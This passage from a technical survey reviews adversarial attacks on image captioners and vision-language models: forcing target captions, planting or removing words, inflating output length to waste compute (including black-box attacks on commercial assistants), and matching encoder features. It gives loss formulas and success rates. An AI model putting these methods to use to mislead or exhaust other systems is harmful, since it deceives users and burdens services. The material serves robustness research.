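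They still recommended the margin loss for testing captioners in general because of defensive distillation, a defense that trains a network to output probabilities very close to 0 or 1. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is almost zero at both extremes, so the attacker has almost no gradient to follow. But the attack uses the logarithm of p, whose derivative with respect to the same logit is 1 − p. This is close to 1 for an unlikely target word, so the gradient should vanish only if the software rounds p to zero before taking the logarithm.

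### Finding c, and the results on MSCOCO

The best c differs from image to image. Chen and colleagues started at 1 and multiplied c by 10 until the attack succeeded, then tried values between the successes and failures to reduce the distortion. If 1 fails and 10 works, for example, the next value is 5.5, and if that works too, the next is 3.25. They tried at most five values per image. The 38 seconds they report for 1,000 steps cover one value, since the code runs all the steps for each c. A full search would take about three minutes on the same graphics card.

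On 1,000 MSCOCO validation images, attacks using the margin loss made Show-and-Tell produce the exact target caption 95.8% of the time, with an average ℓ2 distortion of 2.213 among the successful images. Attacks using the log-probability loss succeeded 95.4% of the time, with an average distortion of 1.858.

These distortions are tiny. The captioner's encoder, Inception-v3, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, which have 268,203 color values. An ℓ2 distortion of 2.213 spread evenly over them would change each value by 0.0043 on a scale from −1 to 1, about half a brightness step in an 8-bit image. Real perturbations are uneven, but many of the changes must be smaller than a step. Saving the image as an 8-bit file rounds them to whole steps, which could undo some attacks.

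A successful attack usually changed more than the top caption. For a photograph of a man with a tennis racquet, the target was "A woman brushing her teeth in a bathroom." The second and third captions also described a woman brushing her teeth, one of them in front of a mirror. For the stop sign image, the second and third captions both described teddy bears on beds. In these examples, the perturbation seems to have given the image the features of a different scene, which the captioner could describe in several ways.

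When the attack failed, the captions were mostly still close to the target. For each failed image, Chen and colleagues compared the target with the captioner's five most likely captions. At c = 10, the average BLEU-1 was 0.725, about twice the score between old and new captions under their untargeted attack at its strongest setting. Raising c to 10,000 increased the distortion from 3.4 to 23.3, but BLEU-1 barely changed, at 0.723. These failures were therefore probably not due to a weak attack.

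Xu, Wu and colleagues give examples of such failures. One of their targets was "A small boat in a lake with a blue sky in the background", and the captioner stopped after "sky". Another target described a baby on a bed with a laptop, and the captioner added "and a cord". Exact matching counts both as failures, although either caption would mislead a reader as well as the target would.

### Captioners that receive the image once

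Xu, Wu and colleagues tested complete target captions on three captioners. The third was SCST, which resembles Show-Attend-and-Tell but was trained with reinforcement learning. They used two methods that also work when the attacker leaves some words open. GEM raises the probability of the target, while latent SSVMs widen the gap between the target and the strongest wrong caption. Xu, Wu and colleagues also attacked Show-and-Tell with a second encoder:

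| Captioner | Encoder | Decoder receives image features | Exact matches, GEM | Exact matches, latent SSVMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | ResNet-101 | At every word | 99.26% | 98.06% |
| SCST | ResNet-101 | At every word | 99.20% | 98.04% |
| Show-and-Tell | Inception-v3 | Once | 44.04% | 49.24% |
| Show-and-Tell | ResNet-101 | Once | 34.28% | 36.58% |

On Show-Attend-and-Tell, GEM failed on only 37 of 5,000 targets. Show-and-Tell was much harder to control. Xu, Wu and colleagues attribute this to its decoder receiving the image features only once. To affect the seventh word, a change in the pixels has to persist through six updates of the decoder's memory, and the gradient has to pass back through the same updates. In the other two captioners, every word has a direct connection to the image.

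They checked this by measuring success at each of the first seven word positions in Show-and-Tell's captions, and found that the success rate fell toward the later positions. The result fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it. Once a caption departs from the target, the following words have the wrong context and may shift position, so later positions would fail more often in any captioner.

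The two rows with a ResNet-101 encoder are better evidence. Their success rates are 99.26% and 34.28%, so the encoder can't account for the gap. But Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST also have attention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supplying the features repeatedly.

In Xu, Wu and colleagues' examples, the perturbations for Show-and-Tell covered the whole image, while those for the other two captioners clustered in certain areas. In two cases they examined closely, most of the locations with high attention weights lay inside these areas. This makes sense because a location with little weight contributes little to the next word, so its pixels have a small gradient.

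A captioner can still be vulnerable when the image enters at only one point. Show-and-Fool reached a 95.8% success rate on the same architecture with the same type of encoder. Part of the difference may come from how the two groups balanced success against distortion.

### How much distortion a sentence costs

Xu, Wu and colleagues put the balancing constant on the distortion instead of on the loss. GEM maximizes the log probability of the target minus λ‖δ‖₂², so λ plays the role of 1/c. They normally fixed it at 0.1 for every image, but they also tried other values on Show-Attend-and-Tell:

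| λ | Mean ℓ2 distortion (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Exact matches, GEM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.64 | 99.56% |
| 0.01 | 7.67 | 99.52% |
| 0.1 | 4.28 | 99.26% |
| 1 | 1.69 | 94.02% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 41.26% |
| 100 | 0.27 | 1.18% |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 removes about 60% of the distortion and lowers the success rate by only five percentage points. The next increase in λ eliminates more than half of the remaining successes. In the other direction, doubling the distortion adds almost no successes. A targeted attack's success rate therefore means little unless the distortion is also reported.

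Chen and colleagues' average of 2.213 equals about 1.11 on this table's pixel scale. That average covers only the images they attacked successfully, and they searched for a low c for each one. A fixed λ applies the same penalty to easy and hard images, so the attack distorts some more than necessary and fails on others.

### The softmax objection

Xu, Wu and colleagues also found a mistake in the mathematics of Show-and-Fool. The log probability of a word is its logit minus a normalizing term:

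log p(word k) = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Chen and colleagues treated the normalizing term as a constant when deriving their margin loss, which would make maximizing a caption's probability the same as maximizing the sum of its words' logits. But the term changes with the image because it depends on all the logits.

Suppose a perturbation raises every logit in the three-word vocabulary of "dog", "cat" and "bus" by 5, from 3, 2 and 0 to 8, 7 and 5. Each exponential grows by the same factor, e⁵, which cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities do not change. An attacker who wants "cat" and looks only at its logit would see it improve from 2 to 7, but the captioner would still produce "dog".

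The objection is correct, but it doesn't invalidate the attack, because the margin loss uses the difference between two logits. Adding 5 to both leaves that difference unchanged. Chen and colleagues used the sum of logits only as a step toward this loss.

Xu, Wu and colleagues also objected that Show-and-Fool, when it looks for the strongest rival word at a position, assumes that all the earlier words match the target. Latent SSVMs instead compare the target with a complete wrong caption, in which each word depends on the wrong words before it. Show-and-Fool's assumption is harmless for greedy decoding, because a caption whose words all score highest at their positions is the one the captioner generates. Comparing whole captions is more useful under beam search, which also ranks whole captions.

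### A comparison on one checkpoint

To compare the methods directly, Xu, Wu and colleagues ran them all against the same checkpoint, or saved set of trained parameters, of Show-and-Tell. It was the one that Chen and colleagues had attacked. They included the plain sum of logits as a separate method:

| Method | Exact matches | Mean ℓ2 distortion (pixel values from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Fool, sum of logits | 52.26% | 1.52 |
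| Show-and-Fool, margin loss | 65.86% | 1.74 |
| GEM | 71.34% | 2.35 |
| Latent SSVMs | 49.96% | 4.79 |

The sum of logits did worse than the margin loss, as expected from the softmax objection. GEM had the most exact matches, but its distortion was 35% higher than that of the margin loss. Xu, Wu and colleagues warn that the methods have different objectives and optimizers, so comparing them under similar settings doesn't clearly show which is best.

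The settings that Xu, Wu and colleagues used probably put Show-and-Fool at a disadvantage. They fixed the balancing constant at 1, only the first value that Chen and colleagues tried for each image. The later values could explain much of the gap between 65.86% and the original 95.8%. They also used a margin of 10,000, the default in the published code, whereas the original experiment used 1. Gaps between logits don't come close to 10,000, so the loss never levels off for target words that already have the highest logit, and the optimizer keeps distorting the image to widen their lead.

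If the attacker fixes every word, GEM's objective reduces to the target's log probability minus a penalty on distortion. Chen and colleagues had proposed this log-probability loss alongside the margin loss, but the comparison left it out, so GEM is not really a rival to Show-and-Fool in this test. When Chen and colleagues tested both losses, with a separate search for c on each image, the results were within half a percentage point of each other. The choice between the two losses therefore seems to matter less than the search for c.

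Two copies of one architecture, trained on the same dataset, can differ a great deal in how easily an attacker controls them. GEM succeeded on 44.04% of targets against the Show-and-Tell model that Xu, Wu and colleagues had trained, and on 71.34% against Chen and colleagues' version. The software and λ also differed between the two tests, but the larger λ in the second should have lowered the success rate.

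Later work has mostly kept the log probability, including the normalizing term. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) defines a targeted attack on a vision-language model as minimizing the negative log probability of the target sentence. It uses a fixed ℓ∞ budget instead of a penalty on ℓ2 distortion. This removes the search for c, but the attack may change an image more than necessary.

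### Many captions for one image

The same approach works on dense captioning, in which a model describes separate regions of an image. In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018) attacked DenseCap, which proposes 1,000 regions, ranks them by confidence and captions each one. They wanted to know whether having to locate objects first would protect the captions.

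DenseCap's training loss has four terms for finding regions and one for captioning them. Xu, Chen and colleagues kept the correct regions of each image but replaced every caption with the target. They then changed the image to minimize the training loss on these labels plus a penalty on distortion. The attack was designed to leave the regions in place and change only the descriptions. In one example, the model still drew boxes around the plates in a photograph but captioned every plate "a window on a building".

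The first test tried five target captions on 1,000 images each from Visual Genome, a dataset with captions for individual regions, instead of MSCOCO. The attack succeeded on 99.65% of the combinations. In a second test, with 1,000 targets and five images, it succeeded on 97.24%. Both figures use a lenient criterion, which counts an attack as successful if at least one of the model's top five captions has a METEOR score above 0.15 against the target. In the first test, the top caption exactly matched the target on more than half of the images for three of the five targets.

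The attack's success depended more on the target caption than on the image. All 17 failures in the first test had the same target, "white clouds in blue sky", which doesn't look like a difficult phrase.

Chen and colleagues called Show-and-Fool the first work on adversarial examples for image captioning, while Xu, Chen and colleagues claimed theirs was the first study of adversarial examples for vision-language models in general. Aafaq and colleagues later credited Xu, Chen and colleagues with the first attack on a captioning system.

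The dates are consistent with both papers' claims to be first. The first version of Xu, Chen and colleagues' paper, *Can you fool AI with adversarial examples on a visual Turing test?*, appeared in September 2017, and its abstract mentions only visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image. Show-and-Fool followed in December. The version of Xu, Chen and colleagues' paper published at a conference in 2018 included the dense captioning attack. Show-and-Fool therefore has the better claim to be the first attack on captions of whole images, while Xu, Chen and colleagues have the better claim to be the first to attack models that combine images and language.

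The dense captioning attack was meant to preserve the regions. Aafaq and colleagues also describe it as fooling the decoder while leaving the encoder's features unchanged, but that can't be right, because the decoder receives the image only through those features.

### Sentences the captioner has not learned

Almost all of these targets were sentences that the captioner already produced for some other image. Xu, Wu and colleagues also tried passive sentences and attributive clauses in what they call a simple test, for which they give two examples and no success rates. Most of these attacks failed, which suggests that such sentences are hard to produce but does not show that it is impossible. Chen and colleagues expected negative sentences, such as one saying that a man is not holding a phone, to be hard to produce too if the training captions contain none.

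Experiments on visual question answering give a better idea of how strong this limit can be. Xu, Chen and colleagues attacked two models, MCB and N2NMN, using targets that each paired a question with a false answer. When the answer suited the question, the attack succeeded in 94% to 96% of cases. When the answer was of the wrong type, such as a color for a "how many" question, the success rate fell to 7.8% for MCB and 4.6% for N2NMN.

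One failed attack tried to make MCB answer the question "What animal is next to the man?" with "partly", which never follows such a question. The perturbation removed the model's confidence in the correct answer, but the most likely answer became "yes", with a probability of only 4.2%, and "partly" was not among the top five.

The choice of image made almost no difference to whether the attack worked. Xu, Chen and colleagues tried ten question-answer pairs on 5,000 images. The attack worked on every image for nine of the pairs and on none for the tenth. The pair that failed was different for each model, and for N2NMN it was "Who manufactured this plane?" with the answer "japan".

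These models choose from a fixed list of common answers, so the results don't carry over directly to captioners. They also receive a question separately from the image, which the attacker can't change. But a captioner's earlier words have a similar effect. After "A man riding a", a decoder trained on MSCOCO strongly favors words like "wave" or "horse", and the attacker has to overcome that preference by changing only the image. An attacker should be able to produce more sentences with a decoder trained on a wider range of text. Schlarmann and Hein's success with "Please reset your password", a sentence that describes no photograph, is consistent with this.

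## Can an attack plant, place or remove single words, or change a caption's length?

An attacker may care about only one word, such as "gun" in place of "phone". Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore gave Show-and-Fool a second mode, in which the attacker lists keywords that must appear in the caption, in any order. More captions count as a success than when the target is an exact sentence, but the loss is harder to write because the attacker doesn't know where a keyword will appear or which words will come before it.

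### Planting keywords anywhere

For a complete target caption, the margin loss compares each target word with its strongest rival at one known position. The keyword loss makes this comparison at every position and keeps only the most favorable one:

loss = Σ_j min_t max(−m, highest logit of any other word at t − logit of keyword j at t)

The loss takes the minimum over positions, so each keyword has to be the top-scoring word at only one of them. If "frisbee" scores 6 below the top word at the second position and 1.5 below it at the ninth, the loss counts only the 1.5, and the optimizer works on closing that gap.

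The decoder needs earlier words to compute these logits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues first fed it the caption of the unaltered image. After every five optimization steps, they ran the captioner on the altered image and used the new caption instead, so the keywords gradually entered the captions it generated.

Two keywords can compete for one position. Suppose "dog" has the highest logit at the second position with "cat" only 0.5 behind, while at the fifth position "cat" is 2.5 behind the leading word. The loss uses the smallest gap for "cat", which is 0.5, so it is low even though raising "cat" at the second position would only displace "dog". Chen, Zhang and colleagues solved this with a gate. Wherever one keyword already has the highest logit, the gate replaces the other keywords' gaps with a very large number. The smallest gap for "cat" is then at the fifth position, so the optimization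 targets that position instead.

In one example, the captioner described a photograph as "A cake that is sitting on a table". An attack using the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" changed the caption to "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee". The captioner's second-ranked caption included the dog and the frisbee but not the cat.

On 1,000 MSCOCO validation images per experiment, planting keywords in Show-and-Tell's captions worked slightly more often than forcing a complete caption:

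| Target | Success, margin loss | Mean ℓ2 distortion | Success, log-probability loss | Mean ℓ2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 | 99.2% | 1.311 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 | 96.9% | 2.023 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 | 95.7% | 2.120 |
| Complete caption | 95.8% | 2.213 | 95.4% | 1.858 |

Planting one keyword took less distortion than forcing a complete caption, but planting two or three took more, even though keywords leave the captioner more freedom. One possible reason is that a complete target caption gives the decoder the same earlier words throughout the attack. In the keyword attack, those words describe the original image at first and can change every five steps.

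Most failed attacks still put some of the keywords in the caption. With three keywords and the largest c, every failed caption contained at least one keyword, and 58.6% contained two.

The keywords for each attack came from the captioner's description of another photograph, so they already fit together in one caption. For example, an attack with the keywords "soccer", "group" and "playing" made the captioner describe a photograph of a giraffe as "A group of young men playing a game of soccer". The success rates may not hold for words that rarely appear in the same caption, such as "giraffe" and "toothbrush".

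### Fixing some words and leaving others free

To control where words appear, Xu, Wu and colleagues have the attacker write a partial caption, such as "A man riding a _ down a street". The model's caption must match the given words in their positions, but any word can fill the blank. They tried this target on a photograph of a bathroom, and one of their two algorithms filled the blank with "skateboard" and the other with "bike".

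The probability of a partial caption is a sum over every way to fill the gaps. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, three free positions allow 10¹² complete captions, far too many to add up. GEM and latent SSVMs, the two algorithms that Xu, Wu and colleagues also used for complete captions, avoid this sum in different ways.

GEM, short for generalized expectation maximization, alternates between two steps:

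1. It estimates how likely each word is at each free position, going from left to right and taking into account the fixed words and its estimates for earlier free positions.
2. It holds these estimates constant and changes the perturbation to raise the average log probability of the complete captions, weighted by the estimates, minus the penalty on distortion.

Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the perturbation, this average is a lower bound on the log probability of the partial caption, which the attacker wants to increase. Raising the average therefore raises the bound. To keep the second step manageable, GEM considers only the three most likely words at each free position. Three free words then give 27 combinations instead of 10¹². Five free words before a fixed one give 243, and because graphics memory was limited, Xu, Wu and colleagues chose fixed words only from the second to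 the seventh positions.

A latent structural support vector machine, or latent SSVM, works with one complete caption at a time:

1. It fills each free position with the likeliest word, from left to right, which turns the partial target into a complete caption.
2. It looks for the strongest rival caption. At each fixed position, every wrong word gets a bonus of 1 on its log probability, so a wrong word can win even if it is somewhat less likely than the right one.
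3. It changes the perturbation to raise the probability of the completed target and lower that of the rival, then repeats the search for a rival. After several rounds, it fills the free positions again.

The bonus acts as a safety margin, so a fixed word beats a wrong word only if it is more than e (about 2.7) times as likely. Show-and-Fool requires the same ratio when its margin is 1.

### Why free words make the attack harder

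Xu, Wu and colleagues tested both algorithms on Show-Attend-and-Tell with 5,000 targets of each type, five for each of 1,000 MSCOCO images:

| Target caption | Success, GEM | Success, latent SSVMs |
|---|---|---|
| All words fixed | 99.26% | 98.06% |
| One word free | 91.54% | 91.26% |
| Two words free | 75.90% | 84.66% |
| Three words free | 56.04% | 75.26% |
| Only three words fixed | 89.20% | 70.80% |
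| Only two words fixed | 86.20% | 73.10% |
| Only one word fixed | 89.08% | 85.00% |

Leaving a word free can make the target caption harder to produce, because the word the captioner chooses changes the context for every fixed word after it. Xu, Wu and colleagues give an example in their supplementary material. The target was "A _ of people playing _ game of soccer", and the result was "A small of people playing soccer in a field". The captioner filled the second gap with "soccer" because "playing soccer" is a common phrase. After that, "game of soccer" no longer fitted, and the captioner got all three words wrong. With a complete target, the attacker would have fixed "a" in that gap, and "game of soccer" would still have fitted.

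This problem remains when most of the words are free, but the attack also has fewer words to get right. If only one word is fixed, many different captions count as successes, which explains why the success rate doesn't keep falling as the attacker frees more of the caption.

The same trade-off appears in Show-and-Tell, which was much harder to control. Freeing one word raised GEM's success rate from 44.04% to 50.34% and that of latent SSVMs from 49.24% to 58.08%. With three free words, the rates fell to 34.08% and 39.78%.

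On Show-Attend-and-Tell, latent SSVMs did better than GEM with two or three free words, perhaps because they use the words that the captioner currently rates most likely. GEM optimizes over up to 27 combinations, most of which the captioner won't produce. But GEM did better on this captioner when only a few words were fixed, and it used less distortion for every type of target. Xu, Wu and colleagues decline to rank the two methods, because the results depend on the penalty for distortion and, for latent SSVMs, on the size of the bonus. In the tests with complete captions, latent SSVMs took an average of 28 seconds per image, compared with 95 for GEM.

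Attacks seem to succeed much less often when the word must appear at a fixed position. On Show-and-Tell with the same type of encoder, GEM put a single word in the correct position in 46.06% of attacks, while Show-and-Fool planted a single keyword anywhere in the caption in 97.1%. However, the trained models differed and Show-and-Fool searched for a good value of c for each image, so the fixed position may not explain the whole gap.

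An attack can succeed by this criterion without producing a usable caption. With only "riding" fixed, one attack on the bathroom photograph produced "A small riding on a boat in a bathroom". But when "cat", "sitting" and "of" were fixed, a photograph of a yellow train got the caption "A cat sitting in front of a train". The train is really there, so a reader who knew roughly what the picture showed would have less reason to doubt this caption than one that changed the whole scene.

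### Changing one word and keeping the rest

Neither method requires the other words to describe the original image. To change only one detail, an attacker can replace a word in the captioner's own caption and use the result as a complete target. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) did this with MSCOCO images and a captioner built from convolutional networks. The attack changed the second word of the caption to "dog" and kept the rest.

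One version of this attack alters the image's colors instead of adding faint noise. It stops once the captioner produces the target in consecutive steps. The paper presents the experiment as a proof of concept, so it shows that such an edit is possible but not how often it works. The paper also argues that changing exactly one word of a caption is harder than attacking a classifier, because the perturbation has to change what the captioner recognizes in one place while preserving everything that supports the other words.

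### Removing a word

In *Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) tried to make a captioner leave out chosen words but still describe the rest of the picture correctly. They call this task masked image captioning. Lowering the probability of a target word such as "dog" at every position isn't enough, because the captioner might write "puppy" or "cat" instead, or produce an incoherent sentence.

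Show, Mask, and Tell trains a noise generator that produces the perturbations. The three parts of its loss penalize the presence of the target words, errors in the description of the remaining content, and unwanted noise in the image. The attacker doesn't need to retrain the captioner or label any data.

Ji and colleagues used MSCOCO to build a benchmark for removing target words from captions, and tested two captioners on it. The attack removed 93.8% and 91.9% of the target words, while accuracy on the remaining content was 97.3% and 97.4%. An attacker can therefore keep something out of a caption without making the caption obviously wrong.

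Ordinary caption scores measure this attack poorly. If the correct caption is "A man holding a phone in front of a store" and the captioner writes "A man in front of a store", every word in the new caption also appears in the correct one, so BLEU-1 lowers the score only through its brevity penalty. Human MSCOCO captions also leave objects out, so a missing object may not count against the caption. Ji and colleagues proposed a separate measure, Attack Quality, for this task.

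### Delaying the end of a caption

An attacker can also target a caption's length instead of its meaning. The decoder runs once for every word or, in newer models, once for every token (a word or part of a word). It stops when it generates the stop symbol or reaches a preset limit. Delaying the stop symbol makes the captioner use more time and energy, which could drain a phone's battery or tie up a shared server.

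Chen, Song and colleagues (2022), in *NICGSlowDown*, attacked captioners in this way. The first part of their loss lowers the logit of the stop symbol relative to the other words:

stop loss = average over positions of (logit of the stop symbol − probability-weighted average of all logits)

If the weights are held constant when computing the gradient, this loss has the same gradient as the average log probability of the stop symbol, so minimizing it makes stopping less likely at every position.

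This may not be enough to lengthen the caption. In one example, the captioner generates a five-word caption and then gives the stop symbol a probability of 0.91. If those five words stay the same, the decoder still reaches the sixth position after a complete sentence, so it is still likely to stop. The second part of the loss therefore applies the same formula to the words that the captioner currently generates, which pushes it away from its usual sentence. The full loss is the sum of these two parts and a penalty for perturbations above a chosen size.

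Chen, Song and colleagues tested an attack on caption length against two captioners trained on MSCOCO. With perturbations limited by ℓ2 distortion, the attack raised the number of decoder runs by 434% for one and 409% for the other, and processing time on a graphics card by 297% and 193%. Time rose less, as expected, since the encoder still processes the image only once. A PGD attack aimed at accuracy instead of length raised the number of runs by only 48% and 19%.

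These increases may depend more on the length limit than on the attack. The captioners had to stop after 60 words, because the longest training caption had 53. A caption that normally takes 11 or 12 decoder runs can't grow by much more than 430% before it reaches that limit, and many of the attacked captions probably did reach it. With a limit of 30, the same captions could have grown by only about 150% to 170%. Chen, Song and colleagues argue that a suitable limit is hard to choose, since human captions vary greatly in length, even for the same image.

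The attack also brought the BLEU scores close to zero. The captions were probably wrong, but low BLEU scores don't prove it, because a correct ten-word description followed by 50 unnecessary words would also score badly.

### Longer outputs from vision-language models

Vision-language models usually have much higher length limits, because they also have to answer questions that need long replies. They often choose words at random according to their probabilities, too, so an attacker can't rely on pushing down one particular sentence. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, designed an attack for these conditions. It combines three losses:

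- The first is the average probability of the stop symbol over all positions.
- The second is the distance between the model's word probabilities and a uniform distribution. Minimizing it makes the model less certain of each word.
- The third rewards variety among the decoder's internal vectors for the generated tokens. The number of independent directions among these vectors, known as the rank, is hard to optimize, so the attack maximizes the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values of the matrix they form) instead.

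Gao and colleagues used PGD with 1,000 steps, a budget of 8/255 and a limit of 512 tokens. They attacked 1,000 MSCOCO images on each of four models:

| Model | Tokens, original image | Tokens, attacked image | Seconds, original | Seconds, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.03 | 318.66 | 0.21 | 5.13 |
| BLIP-2 | 8.82 | 226.72 | 0.39 | 7.97 |
| InstructBLIP | 63.79 | 140.35 | 2.97 | 6.15 |
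| MiniGPT-4 | 45.29 | 321.35 | 10.39 | 67.14 |

Gao and colleagues summarize the results as a 7.87-fold increase in length, but the increase varied widely between models. It was 32-fold for BLIP and 2.2-fold for InstructBLIP. The 7.87 figure is the average attacked length divided by the average original length, so models that already wrote long captions influence it more. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of such attacks, also reports delays of about 2 to 24 times the normal response time.

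Suppressing the stop symbol only partly explains the longer outputs. On BLIP-2, the loss that suppresses it produced 119 tokens on its own, the uncertainty loss alone produced 140, and all three losses together produced 227. A perturbation budget of 2/255 was enough to produce 92 tokens, about ten times the normal length.

The attack also made the captions less accurate. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the image rose from 11% to 80% for BLIP and from 19% to 47% for MiniGPT-4. A model that is kept from ending its caption after it has described the image has to add more content.

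### From variety to endless loops

*LingoLoop Attack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) later took the opposite approach, encouraging the model to repeat itself. Fu and colleagues noticed that a model is more likely to stop after some types of word than others, and more likely after punctuation, for example, than after an adjective. They measured these probabilities on thousands of images and used them to weight the loss on the stop symbol, so the attack suppresses stopping most strongly where the model is most likely to stop. A second loss shrinks the decoder's internal vectors, because they had found that small, similar vectors occur with repetitive text, which has no natural place to end.

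On 200 MSCOCO images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a limit of 1,024 tokens, LingoLoop raised the average output of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 66.64 tokens to 1,020.38, and its response time from 2.24 seconds to 32.94. Verbose Images, the attack by Gao and colleagues, reached 394.74 tokens on the same model. InternVL3-8B was more resistant to LingoLoop, which lengthened its outputs from 76.31 to 554.41 tokens.

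The weighting by word type seems to matter less than the paper suggests. In a test on 100 images with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, suppressing the stop symbol equally at every position gave 844 tokens, and adding the weights raised this to 927. Verbose Images reached only 328 on a similar set, although it also suppresses the stop symbol. Its other two losses may have hindered it on this model, or it may have needed more than the 300 steps Fu and colleagues allowed it.

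When the limit was raised to 2,048 tokens, all 100 attacked MSCOCO images in a test produced outputs of that length. If a model is stuck in a loop, the limit determines how much computation the attack uses.

All of these attacks used the model's gradients. *ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attack can work using only the model's finished responses. The attack changes at most 5% of the image area. It tries many patterns, keeps those that produce the longest responses, and combines and alters them to make new ones. It then makes the changes fainter while the response stays long. On 1,000 MSCOCO images, InternVL3-8B's responses rose to an average of 1,022 tokens, against a limit of 1,024, while BLIP's rose to only 30, against a limit of 512.

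Xing and colleagues also attacked three commercial services, with at most 500 queries to each. Responses became 81.5% longer for ChatGPT-5, 42.4% longer for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 37.6% longer for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Waiting times were 1.82 to 2.29 times as long as normal. Claude had the smallest increase in length but the largest in waiting time, so the number of tokens can't be the only cause of the delay.

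Many of the long outputs are repetitive, so one countermeasure is to penalize words that the model has already used. Fu and colleagues found that LingoLoop still reached the limit of 1,024 tokens with penalties of up to 1.15. Forbidding any repeated two-token sequence didn't help either, and it lengthened the captions for unaltered images from 68 to 207 tokens. Xing and colleagues had more success with a penalty of 1.2, which shortened attacked responses by 45% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 66% on InternVL3-8B. But it also changed the responses to unaltered images, for 94 of the 100 tested on Qwen3-VL-8B and 51 of the 100 tested on InternVL3-8B.

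## Is it enough to attack the image encoder?

Most of the attacks described so far use gradients through the whole captioner, so the attacker has to know the decoder. The encoder is often easier to obtain, because many captioners use a public image classifier such as Inception-v3. An attacker might fool the classifier with a standard attack and hope the mistake carries over into the caption.

Attacking only the image encoder mostly failed when Chen and colleagues tried it on Show-and-Tell while testing Show-and-Fool. They took 800 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3 classified correctly and altered each one to get a randomly chosen wrong label. They used two attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and I-FGSM, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. Both attacks produced the chosen label every time, but the captions matched it for only 22.4% of the images altered with Carlini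 and Wagner's attack and 34.5% of those altered with I-FGSM. Both figures use their lenient criterion, which also accepts words for broader categories.

The attacks were not too weak. I-FGSM's average ℓ2 distortion was 15.596, about seven times what Show-and-Fool needed to force an exact caption. Carlini and Wagner's attack was set to put the wrong label's logit 10 above every other, which would make that label about 22,000 times as likely as the next most likely one.

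### Why the wrong label doesn't reach the caption

Show-and-Tell's decoder never receives the label. It receives a vector v of 2,048 features, which Inception-v3 computes just before its final layer. The classifier's final layer converts the same vector into 1,000 logits:

logits = Wv + b

An attacker only has to raise one logit above the others to change the label. Suppose three of the features measure how much a picture looks like a sign, a road and a vegetable. A photograph of a stop sign scores 5, 4 and 1. If the label "stop sign" depends on the first feature and "broccoli" on the third, raising the third to 6 changes the label. The decoder still receives a 5 for the sign and a 4 for the road, so it may well still describe a stop sign beside a road.

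Real features are not this tidy, but v can still change without affecting the logits. Since there are 2,048 features and only 1,000 logits, it can do so in at least 1,048 independent directions, and the decoder may use all of them.

Fine-tuning may also have contributed to the failure. Developers often adjust the encoder's parameters while training a captioner, and Chen and colleagues mention that their encoder was fine-tuned this way. If they attacked the original classifier, its parameters differed from the encoder's, and that alone may have made some of the attacks fail.

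### Copying the features of another photograph

An attacker who knows the encoder can target the features themselves. If an altered image has exactly the same features as some other photograph, any decoder that doesn't choose words at random will give both the same caption. Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, turned this into an attack that minimizes:

‖f(I) − f(I_target)‖₂² / d

Here f(I) is the list of features the encoder computes for image I, and d is the number of features. The attacker needs a target photograph instead of a target sentence and never runs the decoder.

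Chaturvedi and Garain's first attacks started from a blank image. The resulting images looked like noise to a person, but in tests on 1,000 MSCOCO validation images, Show-and-Tell gave them exactly the same caption as the target photograph in 74.0% of cases, and Show-Attend-and-Tell did so in 81.0%.

For more natural-looking results, they started from a photograph of a tray of food and took fewer, smaller steps. They also ran attacks that use the decoder from the same starting photograph. They report the noise as a signal-to-noise ratio, which the last column converts into a typical change per color value:

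| Captioner | Attack | Exact matches | Seconds per image | Typical change, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Tell | Feature matching | 56.9% | 7.61 | 16 |
| Show-and-Tell | Show-and-Fool | 95.1% | 177.93 | 0.6 |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | Feature matching | 50.3% | 7.78 | 13 |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | GEM | 77.1% | 20.69 | 2.4 |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | Latent SSVMs | 82.1% | 18.73 | 2.0 |

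Feature matching was fast, but it succeeded less often than the other attacks and changed the image far more. Chaturvedi and Garain point out that the other attacks can also exploit weaknesses in the decoder, and can stop as soon as the desired caption appears. Feature matching is also harder than necessary, because it involves reproducing features that may not affect the caption. But its loss doesn't penalize distortion, so the attack may need much less noise than these images contain.

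The match holds only for the encoder the attacker used. Chaturvedi and Garain gave the 1,000 images made for Show-and-Tell to Show-Attend-and-Tell, which had a different encoder. Show-Attend-and-Tell produced only 15 different captions, all of which suited the tray of food. The success rate also fell when they used the encoder's original parameters instead of the captioner's fine-tuned ones, so using the right type of encoder may not be enough.

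Chaturvedi and Garain's original explanation was that encoders discard information, so many different images end up with the same features. They tested this on i-RevNet, a classifier whose design guarantees that no two images have identical features. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, they could still make it assign one photograph the class of another in 86 of 100 cases, and with 10/255 they succeeded in all 100. An encoder that preserves all the information in an image can therefore still give very different images features similar enough to change the predicted class. Reproducing another image's exact caption probably requires a closer match between the features.

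### Training a generator to match features

Aafaq and colleagues also matched features, but trained a second neural network, a generator, to produce the perturbation. They describe their attack as the first on captioning through the encoder alone, though *Mimic and Fool* appeared two years earlier. Its loss has nearly the same form:

loss = ‖φ(I_source + δ) − φ(I_target)‖₂²

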